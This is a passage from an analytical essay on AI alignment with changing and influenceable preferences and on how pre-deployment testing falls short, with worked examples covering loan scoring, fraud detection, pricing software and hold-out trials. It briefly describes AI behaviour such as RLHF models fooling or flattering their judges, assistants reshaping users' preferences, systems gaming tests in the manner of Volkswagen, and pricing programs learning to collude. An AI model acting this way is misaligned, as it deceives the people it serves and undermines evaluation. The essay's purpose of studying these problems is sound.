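where sₜ is the situation at time t, aₜᴴ and aₜᴿ are the actions of the human and the robot, and γ determines how much later rewards count. θ stands for the person's goal. Because the machine cannot see θ, it has to infer it from what the person does.

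Suppose a student asks an assistant for help with an essay, and the assistant thinks she is equally likely to want a finished draft or to want to learn how to argue. The right kind of help is worth 10 and the wrong kind −10, so guessing has an expected value of 0. Asking her subtracts 1 but guarantees the right kind of help, for a value of 9, so the assistant asks. If it were 99 percent sure, guessing would have an expected value of 9.8, and asking would waste her time. *The Off-Switch Game* finds a similar loss in its own setting, where making a robot more uncertain than necessary lowers the value it can expect to produce.

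*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. With a simulated builder, the assistant reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158, and the pair completed 80 percent of the house, compared with 71 percent for the builder alone. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When a player broke a block because a wall was too high, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other excess blocks.

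Assistance games partly solve the problem of outdated goals. The machine treats what people say and do as evidence about the goal, so a gap between the evidence and the goal need not mislead it. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this removes an incentive for deception in RLHF, where a model can earn reward by fooling the people who judge it. But the machine needs an accurate model of how people express their goals. The game also sets the goal, θ, once at the start. The assistant learns more about a builder's plan as it works, but the scoring doesn't adjust if she decides halfway through that she wants a garden instead.

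### Assistants that keep learning can still fall behind

An assistant could allow for changing goals by giving recent behaviour more weight. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what might happen if such an assistant also influences its user. In their model, the values that best suit current conditions move at a steady speed v. The user adapts to the conditions at rate w, the assistant updates its picture of the user at rate λ, and the assistant's advice pulls the user back towards that picture with strength α. In the long run, the user's values lag behind by

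(α + λ) / (λw) × v.

With w at 0.05 and no influence from the assistant, the lag is 20v, the distance conditions move in 20 steps. With α and λ both at 0.1, the model's defaults, the lag doubles to 40v. If the assistant updates five times as fast, it falls to 24v. The distance between the user and the assistant's picture of the user is v/λ, which does not depend on α. A user who judges the assistant by the accuracy of that picture will therefore notice nothing wrong as the assistant's influence grows and both the user and the picture fall further behind conditions.

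The analysis consists of a calculation and simulations, with no data about real users. It assumes that one set of values best suits each set of conditions and that people tend to move towards it, so it is of little use for cases where people would be right to resist the times. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such resistance can be morally necessary.

### When the assistant changes what people want

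*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the harder case, in which the machine's actions affect θ, the person's preferences. It assumes that the machine has exact information about what the person wants now and how each action would change it. This assumption removes the uncertainty that assistance games deal with, but does not settle which preferences the machine should act on.

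Suppose Maya starts a term wanting to learn to write. Her assistant can coach her, edit her drafts, write her essays or do nothing, but it has to do the same thing all term. Coaching wears her out, and having her essays written makes her lose interest in learning, so either way she wants only finished essays by the second half of term. If the assistant edits or does nothing, she still wants to learn. The first two columns of numbers show how she would rate half a term of each option, depending on what she wants. The last three give totals for the whole term, using her initial preferences throughout, her present preferences in each half, or her later preferences, which are those she has at the end of term.

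| The assistant | Wants to learn | Wants finished essays | Initial | Present | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Coaches her | 10 | 1 | **20** | 11 | 2 |
| Edits her drafts | 7 | 4 | 14 | **14** | 14 |
| Writes her essays | 1 | 10 | 2 | 11 | **20** |

An assistant that followed Maya's initial preferences would coach her, one that followed her present preferences would edit her essays, and one that followed her later preferences would write them. Asking her more questions would not settle which preferences to follow, because the assistant already has all her answers.

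Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, including these three. The table applies each one to Maya.

| Standard | Choice for Maya | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Coach | The assistant gets no credit for making her easier to please | It can hold her to wishes she has outgrown, or make her miserable while fulfilling them |
| Present preferences at each moment | Edit | She is the one living through each moment | Over a long enough period, changing her can pay off |
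| Later preferences | Write | People often judge better in hindsight | Any influence is acceptable if it leaves her satisfied |
| Preferences she would have had without the assistant | Coach | This allows for ordinary changes of mind | The assistant gets no credit for helping her to better preferences, and may still change her |
| Present preferences, but only if the assistant leaves their development unchanged | Edit | This rules out influence | It rules out good influence too, and may leave little to do |
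| Present preferences, looking only one step ahead | Coach | The assistant cannot plan to profit from changing her | Some harmful influence, such as clickbait, pays off at once, and the assistant is less capable |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Coach or write | This works well if one set is clearly right | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it may still change her |
| Best option that is no worse than doing nothing by any of her possible preferences | Edit | No version of Maya loses | Often, only doing nothing qualifies |

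Editing satisfies the standard that rules out influence because Maya goes on wanting to learn, as she would have without the assistant. It also satisfies the standard that protects every version of Maya, because she would rate editing above doing nothing whether she wanted to learn or wanted finished essays. If the assistant could not edit, both of these cautious standards would require it to do nothing. Following her present preferences also depends on comparing ratings she gives at different times. If her ratings were twice as high whenever she wanted finished essays, the total rating for writing the essays would be 21, and the assistant would write them instead of editing.

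Tomašev and colleagues note that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to a person's past, present and future values together. Someone still has to choose the weights. Suppose Maya's assistant takes a weighted average of the initial and later totals. It would coach her if her initial preferences had more than two-thirds of the weight, edit if they had between one-third and two-thirds, and write the essays if they had less than one-third.

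Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods follow some of these standards, though nobody chose them. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come closest to using present preferences. RLHF comes closest to using later ones, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may have flattered or misled them. Training a system for a long time on a reward learned at the start resembles using initial preferences. These comparisons rely on simplifying assumptions. Regular retraining may not help, because once Maya wants only finished essays, her new feedback will reflect that.

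A formula that uses only people's ratings before and after they are influenced may be unable to give the right answer in every case. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he would hate beforehand and welcome afterwards. In another, a fitness app can nudge Diana off the couch, which she resents while she is tired and appreciates once she has energy. The ratings are identical in both cases, but many people would object to the first influence and accept the second.

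*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests looking at why a preference changed. An AI system should probably follow a change that comes from careful thought, but perhaps not one that comes from overlooking information. Maya's ratings could be the same whether she had tried both ways of working and decided that her time was better spent on chemistry, or was just exhausted. The assistant would have a good reason to respect her new preference in the first case and to wait in the second.

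## What analysis before deployment can and cannot establish

A college that wants an assistant for students like Maya has to choose one before term starts, when nobody knows how it will affect them. It can rely only on pre-deployment analysis, meaning any proof, test, simulation or argument about a system made before the system is in real use. Such analysis can establish a good deal about the system itself but much less about its effect, which also depends on how people respond.

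The table applies six methods to a model that a bank wants to use for scoring loan applicants.

| Method | What it can establish | What the bank must also assume to predict the model's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A higher stated income never lowers a score if the other entries stay the same | Applicants state their incomes truthfully |
| Benchmark | The model ranked last year's borrowers more accurately than the old one did | Next year's borrowers will be similar |
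| Red-team test | A tester raised a score by moving a debt into a relative's name | Applicants will not find tricks that the testers missed |
| Simulation | If a tenth of applicants overstate their income, defaults rise by a certain amount | Applicants will respond as the simulation assumes |
| Pilot | Defaults fell at one branch over six months | The same will happen when every branch uses the model |
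| Randomised trial | Defaults were lower among applicants whom the bank randomly chose to score with the new model | Results for one applicant do not depend on how the bank scores the others |

The findings in the middle column remain true however people behave later, because each describes the program, a past event or what follows from an assumption. But the bank mainly wants to know whether the model will reduce its losses next year, which also requires the information in the last column.

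### Proofs that hold for every input

Software is easiest to study in isolation when it is what Lehman called an S-type program, judged only by whether it meets a precise specification. For example, a proof that a loan-scoring program never lowers a score because the stated income is higher covers every possible application, including those that applicants have altered to get a loan, so no change in their behaviour can make it false.

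Lehman and Ramil recommend giving each programmer a precise specification, so that S-type programs become the "bricks" of larger systems. This also makes programmers less likely to build in unwritten assumptions. Engineers can then check each brick against its specification without knowing anything about the world, though they may still have to change the specification later. In Lehman and Ramil's example, a compiler, which translates code into instructions a computer can run, can be correct in every detail and still need replacing when the programming language changes.

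Some properties that seem to belong to a program also depend on the people it is applied to. Under the four-fifths rule, an American guideline on discrimination in hiring, each group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Suppose a program shortlists everyone who scores at least 70 on a test, and 60 percent of male applicants and 50 percent of female applicants do. The ratio is 83 percent, so the employer meets the guideline. Then an advertising campaign attracts more women with little experience, and only 45 percent of female applicants reach 70. The ratio falls to 75 percent although the program has not changed, so a proof about the code alone could not have ruled out this result.

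The four-fifths rule is at least precise enough to check. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that safety has no comparable definition, and that much research on it proceeds as if people will know unsafe behaviour when they see it. Without a specification of safety, no one can prove that a system is safe.

### Benchmarks and red-team tests

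A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that developers use to compare systems, gives durable evidence of what a system can do. If a model solves a hard problem that was not in its training data, it was able to solve that problem, and nothing people do later can change that.

An average score is less durable than the rates for each type of case, because it also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a fraud detector catches 90 percent of payments made with stolen cards and 40 percent of those made from hijacked accounts. If the benchmark contains four stolen-card payments for every hijacked-account payment, the detector catches 80 percent of fraud. If fraudsters respond by reversing that ratio, it catches only 50 percent. The two separate rates haven't changed, and the bank could have used them to predict the new figure, so a benchmark is more useful when it reports them separately. It still can't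 measure how well the detector will catch a kind of fraud that criminals haven't invented yet.

Developers can also build a system to do well on the test. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected an emissions test and made the engine run more cleanly than it did on the road. They add that a model is usually one part of a larger system that includes data sources, other programs and people, so benchmarking the model alone can miss failures in the other parts.

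In a red-team test, people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A successful attack proves that the attack is possible, but a run of failures proves much less. If 300 independent attempts all fail, a statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of attempts) gives 95 percent confidence that attempts of the same kind succeed less than 1 percent of the time. If the true rate is one in a thousand, an attacker who makes 5,000 attempts still has a better than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, as Hotmail's spammers did.

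### Simulated responses

A simulation can include people's responses, but only those its designers build in, so its results follow from their assumptions, however realistic they look. It can still show that something is possible before anybody has observed it. Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated competing sellers whose pricing programs learned by trial and error. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level and punished rivals that undercut them, although nobody had programmed them to cooperate. Other economists got different results with different designs, so the simulations did not establish what would happen in real shops.

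Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, suggest that competition authorities could test pricing programs in simulated markets before companies use them. An authority might flag a program that keeps prices high by answering every price cut by a rival with an immediate cut. But a program that passed could still be harmful, because it might behave differently against rivals that the simulation did not include, or learn a new strategy after the test.

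### When a small pilot misleads

Pilots and randomised trials show how people respond to the real system, so analysts do not have to guess. They can still mislead when there is interference, meaning that one participant's result depends on whether others received the treatment. The gym's app failed when fifteen members followed it, but a pilot with three members would not have revealed the problem, because they would have joined four other people at two o'clock and found plenty of free machines.

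The same problem can hide a harm. Software that sets petrol prices automatically became widely available in Germany around 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) studied its effect using price records for every petrol station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018. The records were unusually detailed because German stations have to report each price change in real time.

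No public record shows which stations bought the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from the prices. For each station, they found the week of the sharpest change in each of three measures: how often it altered its price, how large the alterations were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. If at least two of these changes occurred within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. They identified 3,323 adopters, over half of which had changed in the spring or summer of 2017.

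Adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competitors, so comparing them directly with other stations could mislead. The study instead predicted each station's adoption from the share of other stations of the same brand that had adopted. A brand's head office may help all its stations to install new technology, and its decision to do so should not depend on conditions at any one station. It estimated that adoption raised a station's margin, the difference between its price and the wholesale cost after tax, by an average of 0.8 cents a litre, or 9 percent, though the effect differed greatly between markets.

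| Stations in the postcode | Adopters | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | None that the researchers could distinguish from chance |
| Two | One | None |
| Two | Both | Up 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38% |

Where both stations in a pair adopted, prices rose by about 4 euro cents a litre. Better demand forecasts cannot easily explain this, because they should also have helped stations with no competitor. The stations also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station gains little from cutting its price if it expects its rival to match the cut at once.

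Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which fits Calvano's simulations, where the programs took a long time to learn. If an oil company had tried the software for six months at one of the two stations in each of fifty towns, it would probably have found no effect on margins, because the pilot would have been too short and would never have put two of the programs in competition. A regulator who saw the results would have had no reason to worry about motorists.

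The size of the effect is uncertain. Both stations adopted in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 two-station markets. A 2020 draft by Assad and her co-authors estimated that margins rose by 28 percent. Clark and Ershov, who worked on the study, summarise a later version that used four signs of adoption instead of three. In that version, about 20 percent of stations counted as adopters, and margins rose by almost 40 percent where every station in a market of two or three had adopted. Although these estimates differ, the published version (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) again found that margins in these small markets rose only if all the stations adopted.

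A brand might also have changed its pricing policy in some other way when it introduced the software, and the researchers could have mistaken the effect of that change for the software's. As a check, they repeated the station-level analysis with the adoption rate of a random brand, and the effect disappeared, as it should have. They could not tell whether competing stations used the same supplier, which matters because a shared supplier could pass information between them. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies involved.

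### Randomising whole markets

A standard randomised trial would not solve the problem, because it compares treated people with untreated people, and interference affects both groups. Suppose a town has 100 job seekers and 50 vacancies, and a programme helps people apply.

| Job seekers who get help | Success rate with help | Success rate without help | Jobs filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50% | 50 |
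| Half | 60% | 40% | 50 |
| All | 50% | | 50 |

If a programme helps people look for work but creates no jobs, those it helps take vacancies that others would have filled. A trial that helped a random half of job seekers could still correctly show that they were 20 percentage points more likely to get a job than the other half.

Write Y(1, p) for the success rate of people who get help when a share p of all job seekers gets it, and Y(0, p) for the success rate of the rest. The trial measures Y(1, p) − Y(0, p), while a government deciding whether to help everyone needs Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0). The two are related by

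Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, p) − Y(0, p)] + [Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0)] + [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, p)].

The second bracket is the effect on people who get no help, and the third is the effect of extending help from a share p to everyone. Both are −10 points in the town, so the total is 20 − 10 − 10 = 0. To measure these two effects, researchers need places with different values of p.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues used such a design in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (2013) to study job placement assistance for young, educated people in France. They randomly set the share of job seekers to be offered help in each of 235 local labour markets (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent), then randomly chose the individuals within each market. In a market where half got help, the researchers could compare job seekers who got it with those who did not. They could also detect displacement by comparing those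 who did not get help with job seekers in markets where nobody did.

Eight months later, young people assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those left out of it. But Crépon and colleagues report that the gains did not last and seem to have come partly at the expense of eligible job seekers who received no help. This happened especially where jobs were scarce or the job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers. The programme seems to have had very little net benefit, but a trial that randomised only individuals would have made it look much better.

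Researchers could run a similar experiment with petrol stations by installing the software at neither, one or both stations in randomly chosen towns. The experiment would have to run for well over a year to detect the rise that Assad and colleagues found. It would also need many largely separate markets. The French study had an average of 47 markets for each share, but the developer of a chatbot used worldwide may be unable to find even two that are separate enough.

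### The train-test-deploy gap

The position paper *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) argues that interference of this kind is normal for AI. It calls most current research "solipsistic" because developers train and test a system as if nobody would adapt to it.

They start from a standard model of decision-making. A policy, π, determines what a system does in each situation. P gives the probability of each situation that could come next, and R gives the reward. Developers usually treat P and R as fixed, but once people, institutions and other programs adapt to the policy, the probabilities become P_π. Trivedi and colleagues call this endogenous non-stationarity, their term for induced change. If J_train(π) is the total reward that the policy can expect under the old conditions, and J_deploy(π) is the total under the new ones, then

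Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π).

This difference has been named the train-test-deploy gap. The definition does not imply that the gap is large or even positive. For example, owners of two competing petrol stations did better once both had the software than they would have in a test against a rival whose pricing never changed.

Their main claim is that a system optimised without regard to others' responses undermines itself. Formally, this happens when

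∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0,

which means that the adjustment that most improves results on past data makes results in use worse.

Suppose an app times people's shopping for the hours when a shop usually cuts its prices. Based on past data, a customer who leaves all their shopping to the app would save £10 a month, and one who leaves half would save £5. But the shop reduces its discounts as customers time more of their shopping this way. If every customer lets the app time a share θ of their shopping, and r measures how strongly the shop responds, each customer actually saves 10θ − rθ² pounds a month.

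| Share of shopping timed by the app | Saving on past data | Saving if the shop responds weakly (r = 4) | Saving if it responds strongly (r = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £5 | £4 | £3 |
| 100% | £10 | £6 | £2 |

Both responses create a gap, but only the strong one makes savings fall once the app times enough of the shopping. With r at 8, savings peak when the app times 62.5 percent of shopping, and timing more makes customers worse off.

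Trivedi and colleagues prove that a system will undermine itself under certain conditions. The other parties must respond in the way that is best for them, their responses must vary smoothly with the system's policy, the system's gains must depend on their old behaviour, and their responses must harm the system's owner. If the responses are also strong enough, the harm outweighs the direct gain. The mathematics is simple, and the conditions already contain most of the conclusion. We would have to measure a real shop's response to know whether it is closer to 4 or to 8.

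Trivedi and colleagues write that the more aggressively a system exploits past patterns, the faster others adapt and make those patterns obsolete. Their proof does not establish this claim about speed, because it compares results after others have responded, not how quickly they respond. The claim is still plausible, since a bigger loss gives people more reason to act.

The paper cites cases from navigation apps, spelling checkers, car insurance, advertising auctions and other fields. These support the view that people and programs adapt to deployed systems, but they do not compare a stronger system with a weaker one, which the claim about speed requires. Some also do not fit the definition. Drivers who rely on satellite navigation may lose their sense of direction, but this doesn't make the directions worse. Pricing programs that learn to charge high prices don't fit because the definition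 requires responses to harm the owner, and here the rival's adaptation benefits the owner and harms the customers. Spammers' quick response to Hotmail's filters is better evidence, but they may have responded quickly because the filters protected many mailboxes, not because the filters worked well.

A more capable system might also predict the response. An app given the correct value of r, 8, would stop at 62.5 percent. Trivedi and colleagues reply that a powerful new system creates situations with no precedent, that people react to predictions about themselves, and that when each side tries to model the other, the result is a regress that designers have to cut off somewhere. They add that even a perfect forecast would not give a system's owner the right to impose an outcome on everyone else. The first three points are good reasons to expect forecasts to fail in complicated settings, but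 forecasting does not always fail. The school that raised its cut-off to 149 books correctly predicted how parents would respond.

Trivedi and colleagues recommend "dynamic" evaluations, in which the other participants adapt to the system during the test. Designers have to specify how these participants learn, how far each side anticipates the other, what kind of stable outcome the test should measure, and how to compare scores between runs. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that no existing approach meets all these requirements, and that most red-team tests are still run once or in batches, which gives attackers little chance to learn. A dynamic test would have detected the gym's problem if the simulated members followed the app as real ones do, but a designer who expected only eight members to follow it would have passed the same app.

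### Is safety a property of a model?

Programmers routinely use abstraction, treating a component as a set of inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. In "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" (2019), Andrew Selbst and colleagues described five traps this creates for people trying to build fair systems. One is the ripple effect trap, the failure to understand how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the social system it enters.

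Suppose a bank's loan officers used to ask both whether a loan would help the customer and whether the customer would repay it. After the bank introduces a default-risk score, they may gradually stop asking the first question, because only the second has a number on the screen. A test of the model's accuracy would not detect this. A related mistake, the framing trap, is to leave out part of the system that determines whether the result is fair. The model might give the same score to equally risky applicants while officers overrule low scores only for people they know. Designers can use the traps to decide where to look for such problems, but not to predict how large they will be.

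In "AI Safety Is Not a Model Property" (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about safety. A language model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a criminal, because the dangerous part may be a link that the sender adds later. A developer who made the model refuse every email that could help a criminal would also stop it from helping honest businesses. On this view, much of the protection has to come from elsewhere, such as email filters.

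The argument is less convincing for outputs with hardly any harmless use, such as complete instructions for making a nerve agent, and for tendencies that would be worrying almost anywhere, such as hiding mistakes from users. Developers can reasonably test a model for both before release. They can also compare two models in the same setting and find that one does less harm there.

Apple's AirTag, a small tracker for finding lost belongings, shows why the setting still matters. *Approaching Unanticipated Consequences* (Darby, Sawyer and Bencomo, 2023) recounts that people soon used it for stalking and car theft. At the time, an iPhone automatically warned its owner about an unknown tag nearby, but people with Android phones had to run a scan themselves, so the same tag was more dangerous to them. Its developers could have measured its range and accuracy before release, and those results would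 have remained true, but they could not have determined whether it was "safe" without asking who would use it and what phone the person being tracked had.

### A claim that states its conditions

Developers can make pre-deployment analysis more useful by stating what would make its conclusion wrong. A complete claim would give the result, the assumptions it makes about people's behaviour, who would gain by breaking each assumption, how large a response would overturn the result, and what would show that this had happened. In the satisfaction argument, this means writing out K and testing how much of it can fail.

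Suppose a bank tests a loan-scoring model on past loans that all had the same interest rate. The model would have approved 5,000 of the borrowers, of whom 200, or 4 percent, defaulted. The bank plans to charge higher rates to approved applicants with lower scores. It expects to earn an average of £60 on each loan that is repaid and lose £940 on each default, so it breaks even at a default rate of 6 percent. At 4 percent, it would make an average of £20 per loan. The bank also estimates that 14 percent of the applicants the model rejects would default.

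The model should therefore be profitable, with room for two more defaults in every 100 loans. The figures below show how wrong each assumption could be, on its own, before that margin disappeared. They are per 1,000 borrowers whom the model approves on truthful information.

| Assumption | Who gains by breaking it | Response that would overturn the result | Sign that it has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
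| Applicants report their income and debts truthfully | Applicants who would otherwise get no loan, and brokers who earn a commission | 250 people who should have been rejected get loans | Stated incomes bunch just above the level needed, and payslips do not support them |
| Staff follow the model's recommendations | Staff whose bonus depends on the number of loans | Staff approve 250 people whom the model rejected | Approvals against the model's advice increase |
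| Higher interest rates do not cause defaults | Nobody intends it, but the bank gains from the higher rates at first | The extra payments push 20 more borrowers into default | Among borrowers with almost equal scores, those just inside the higher rate default more often |
| Rival lenders do not attract the safest borrowers | Rivals with a more accurate model | 333 of the 960 borrowers who would have repaid go elsewhere | More applicants with high scores turn down the bank's offer |

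The first figure comes from adding 250 borrowers with a default rate of 14 percent to the original 1,000. That gives 40 + 35 = 75 defaults among 1,250 borrowers, or 6 percent. The other figures are calculated the same way.

Smaller responses can together overturn the result. If 100 untruthful applicants get loans, they add 14 defaults, and the higher interest rates then need to cause only 12 more. That makes 66 defaults among 1,100 borrowers, which is again 6 percent. The test result is also uncertain, because with 5,000 loans the true default rate could easily be 4.5 percent, and then 188 untruthful applicants would be enough instead of 250. The 14 percent is the least reliable number, because the bank may never have lent to people like those the model rejects.

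The column on who gains helps the bank decide which assumption to check first. Applicants lose little by overstating their income on a form and may gain a lot from a loan, so there is more incentive to violate the first assumption than the others. The bank could ask for payslips, which makes lying harder, and then revise the claim to allow for forged ones.

The list can only include assumptions someone has thought of. Darby and colleagues ran three workshops in which telecoms staff and computer scientists used prompts to imagine a technology's indirect effects, including effects on people who do not use it. The workshops suggest that such prompts can widen the discussion, but the researchers studied how people used the method, not whether their predictions were right. A bank could also ask its loan officers, brokers and rejected applicants how they would get around the model.

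Rising defaults alone would be a poor warning sign, because a recession causes them too, and they may appear only after the bank has made thousands of bad loans. Most of the signs in the table come earlier. Stated incomes, staff decisions and refused offers are on record before any borrower has missed a payment.

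## Studying and revising a system once it is in use

Suppose the bank introduces its scoring model at every branch, and in the first year the default rate falls from 5 to 4 percent. The manager gives the model the credit. But the economy has also improved, and under the old model the rate might have fallen to 3.5 percent, in which case the new one has made things worse. Write Y(t, S) for the default rate in year t with the new model, and Y(t, 0) for the rate with the old one. The bank wants to know Y(1, S) − Y(1, 0), but it can observe only

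Y(1, S) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, S) − Y(1, 0)] + [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)].

Here −1 = 0.5 − 1.5, and the second bracket is external drift. Once every branch has switched, nobody can observe Y(1, 0), however much data the branches collect.

The model has also shaped the bank's records, because the bank sees repayments only from people the model approved. Similarly, a hospital sees only how patients fared after doctors had acted on a warning. To learn what the model does, the bank needs some observations that the model did not select.

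### Leaving some cases alone

A hold-out is a set of cases that an organisation deliberately leaves untouched by a system so that it can measure the system's effect. Suppose a clinic uses a program to predict which patients will miss an appointment, so that staff can phone them. The program flags 20,000 patients a year, and staff phone all but a random 5 percent. Of the 1,000 they don't phone, 30 percent miss the appointment, compared with 20 percent of the rest. The calls therefore prevent about 10 missed appointments per 100 flagged patients, with a margin of error of about 3. Without the hold-out, staff would have seen only that 20 percent of flagged patients missed their appointments, and might have decided that the program's prediction of 30 percent was too high.

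The hold-out causes about 100 extra missed appointments a year. A 1 percent hold-out would cause only about 20, but the margin of error would grow to more than 6, so the clinic could not tell whether the calls were very useful or hardly worth making.

Leaving some patients unphoned as a hold-out group works because phoning one patient has little effect on whether another turns up. When using a system in one case affects others, as with competing petrol stations or a doctor who works some days with AI and some without, the hold-out has to be a whole town or hospital.

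An organisation that intends to give everyone the system can still introduce it in stages. If half the bank's branches start in January and half in July, the first six months give a fair comparison, provided that the bank chooses the first branches at random. If the keenest managers volunteer to go first, the results will partly reflect their enthusiasm. Staging delays the system for some branches, but often the installers could not have visited every branch at once. The comparison ends in July, however, which is too early to detect slow effects such as the rise in German petrol margins.

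### What a 1 percent check reveals

A fraud detector's alerts do not show how much fraud it misses. A bank can estimate this by checking a random sample of the payments the detector passed, as Deng proposes. For example, a bank that handles a million payments a month might investigate a random 1 percent of those the detector passes.

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Payments flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 |
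| Frauds among them | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Passed payments checked at random | 9,980 | 9,980 |
| Frauds found by the random check | 5 | 20 |
| Estimated frauds missed | 500 | 2,000 |
| Estimated share of all fraud caught | 67% | 33% |

The alerts are identical in March and April, and half of them are frauds each month, so a manager who saw only the alerts would think that nothing had changed. The random check shows that the detector caught two-thirds of fraud in March but one-third in April. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, because the 95 percent ranges for missed frauds, about 160 to 1,170 in March and 1,220 to 3,090 in April, do not overlap.

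Investigators can also use the 20 cases to see what the detector is missing. If 15 of them were payments to accounts less than a week old, the bank could write a rule about new accounts the same day.

At five minutes each, the random checks would take about 830 hours a month, five times as long as the alerts. The bank could save time by checking suspicious payments more often than ordinary ones and weighting the results. Suppose it checks 2 percent of the 98,000 passed payments with middling scores and 0.2 percent of the 900,000 with low scores. Each fraud found in the first group then counts as 50, and each in the second as 500. This takes fewer than 4,000 checks, but the estimate is rougher, because finding one more fraud in the second group adds 500 to the estimated total.

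The random check still depends on the bank's definition of fraud, which may leave out payments that a criminal tricked the customer into making. A measure from outside the bank, such as a survey that asks people whether they have lost money to fraud, does not depend on that definition. However, surveys are slow, and people forget or are too embarrassed to answer. The survey also has to start before the system is in use, so that results from before and after can be compared.

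The bank learns nothing from this about the payments it blocked. To learn about them, it could let through a few small payments that it would otherwise block, chosen at random, and bear any losses itself.

### When a hold-out is unethical

Finding out whether the calls work is worth a few missed appointments. But if good trials had shown that a hospital alarm for a dangerous infection cuts deaths among flagged patients from 10 to 8 percent, it would be wrong to withhold the alarm from 500 of those patients a year. About ten more of them would die each year, and the hospital would learn little that it did not already know.

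The same hold-out could be justified if nobody had tested the alarm, because the alarm might do nothing or draw staff away from sicker patients. Giving it to everybody would also be an experiment on patients, but one without a comparison group. The case for a hold-out weakens as evidence comes in, so the hospital should decide beforehand what result will end it, and ask people who did not build the alarm to review the data. The hospital could also compare patients just above the alarm's threshold with those just below it, whose risks are almost equal. This would not withhold an alarm from anyone who would normally trigger it, but it would reveal little about the alarm's effect on the sickest patients.

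### Collingridge's dilemma

Hold-outs and baseline surveys are easiest to arrange before launch, but at that point nobody has seen a problem that would justify the expense. David Collingridge described this difficulty for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to say what to change. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In his example, engineers in 1908 could easily have changed the car's design but could not have foreseen its effect on city air.

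Forecasts can make this entrenchment worse. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the hedging circle, in which energy planners expect demand to grow and build plenty of power stations to be safe. Consumers get used to plentiful energy and use more of it, so the forecast comes true. The planners then have little reason to ask whether a smaller system would have been enough.

Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to predict a new technology's effects. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and it does little damage before they fix it.

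Consider a hospital that is choosing between two programs for scheduling operations. Program A saves £100,000 a year by replacing the clerks, but going back to the old way would cost £300,000. Program B saves £80,000 because some clerks stay to correct its schedules, and going back would cost £20,000. If p is the chance that the hospital has to abandon the program after a year, then in thousands of pounds

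A is worth 100 − 300p, and B is worth 80 − 20p.

B is the better choice if p is greater than about 7 percent.

The calculation also shows the weakness that Croy (1996) found in the advice in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Being able to correct a decision costs money, in this case £20,000 a year. To know whether that is worth paying, the hospital has to estimate p and the cost of going back, but Collingridge held that such predictions are impossible early on. Croy adds that mistakes may turn out to be trivial, and that speed may matter more than flexibility in an emergency, such as the search for a cure for AIDS. He suggests developing several options and making sure some are easy to correct.

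Croy is right that the advice needs some prediction, but a rough one is often enough. The hospital needs to know only whether the chance of abandoning program A is clearly above or below 7 percent, not what will go wrong with it. Croy himself argues that ignorance comes in degrees, since people in 1990 could foresee the effects of an electric car much better than people in 1908 could foresee those of a car.

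When an organisation goes back to its old software, restoring the old practice is usually harder than restoring the program. Reinstalling the program may take an afternoon, but by then the clerks have found other jobs and nobody remembers which surgeons run late. A hold-out also helps here, because the people who handle the cases kept off the new system keep using the old way of working.

### Keeping a record of assumptions

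An organisation can correct a mistake quickly only if somebody notices it. Lehman and Ramil advise programmers to record each assumption when they make it, even if it is obviously true at the time, along with an estimate of how likely it is to change. The team should review the whole set when it plans a new release. Between releases, it should review each kind of assumption more or less often depending on how likely it is to change, and whenever an event casts doubt on it.

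The bank might check every month that applicants state their incomes truthfully, since they have a reason to lie. It could check once a year that most borrowers are paid monthly, and review the rules on interest rates only when the law changes. Next to each entry it could list the warning signs it worked out before launch. Lehman and Ramil also recommend that, where possible, different people write and validate the software, because programmers may not question their own assumptions. They also recommend that the team have ready access to specialists in the activity the program serves.

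They admit that some of this may be difficult or expensive, and leave open whether following their recommendations would make much difference to how software evolves. Random checks and outside surveys are more likely to expose assumptions that nobody thought to record.

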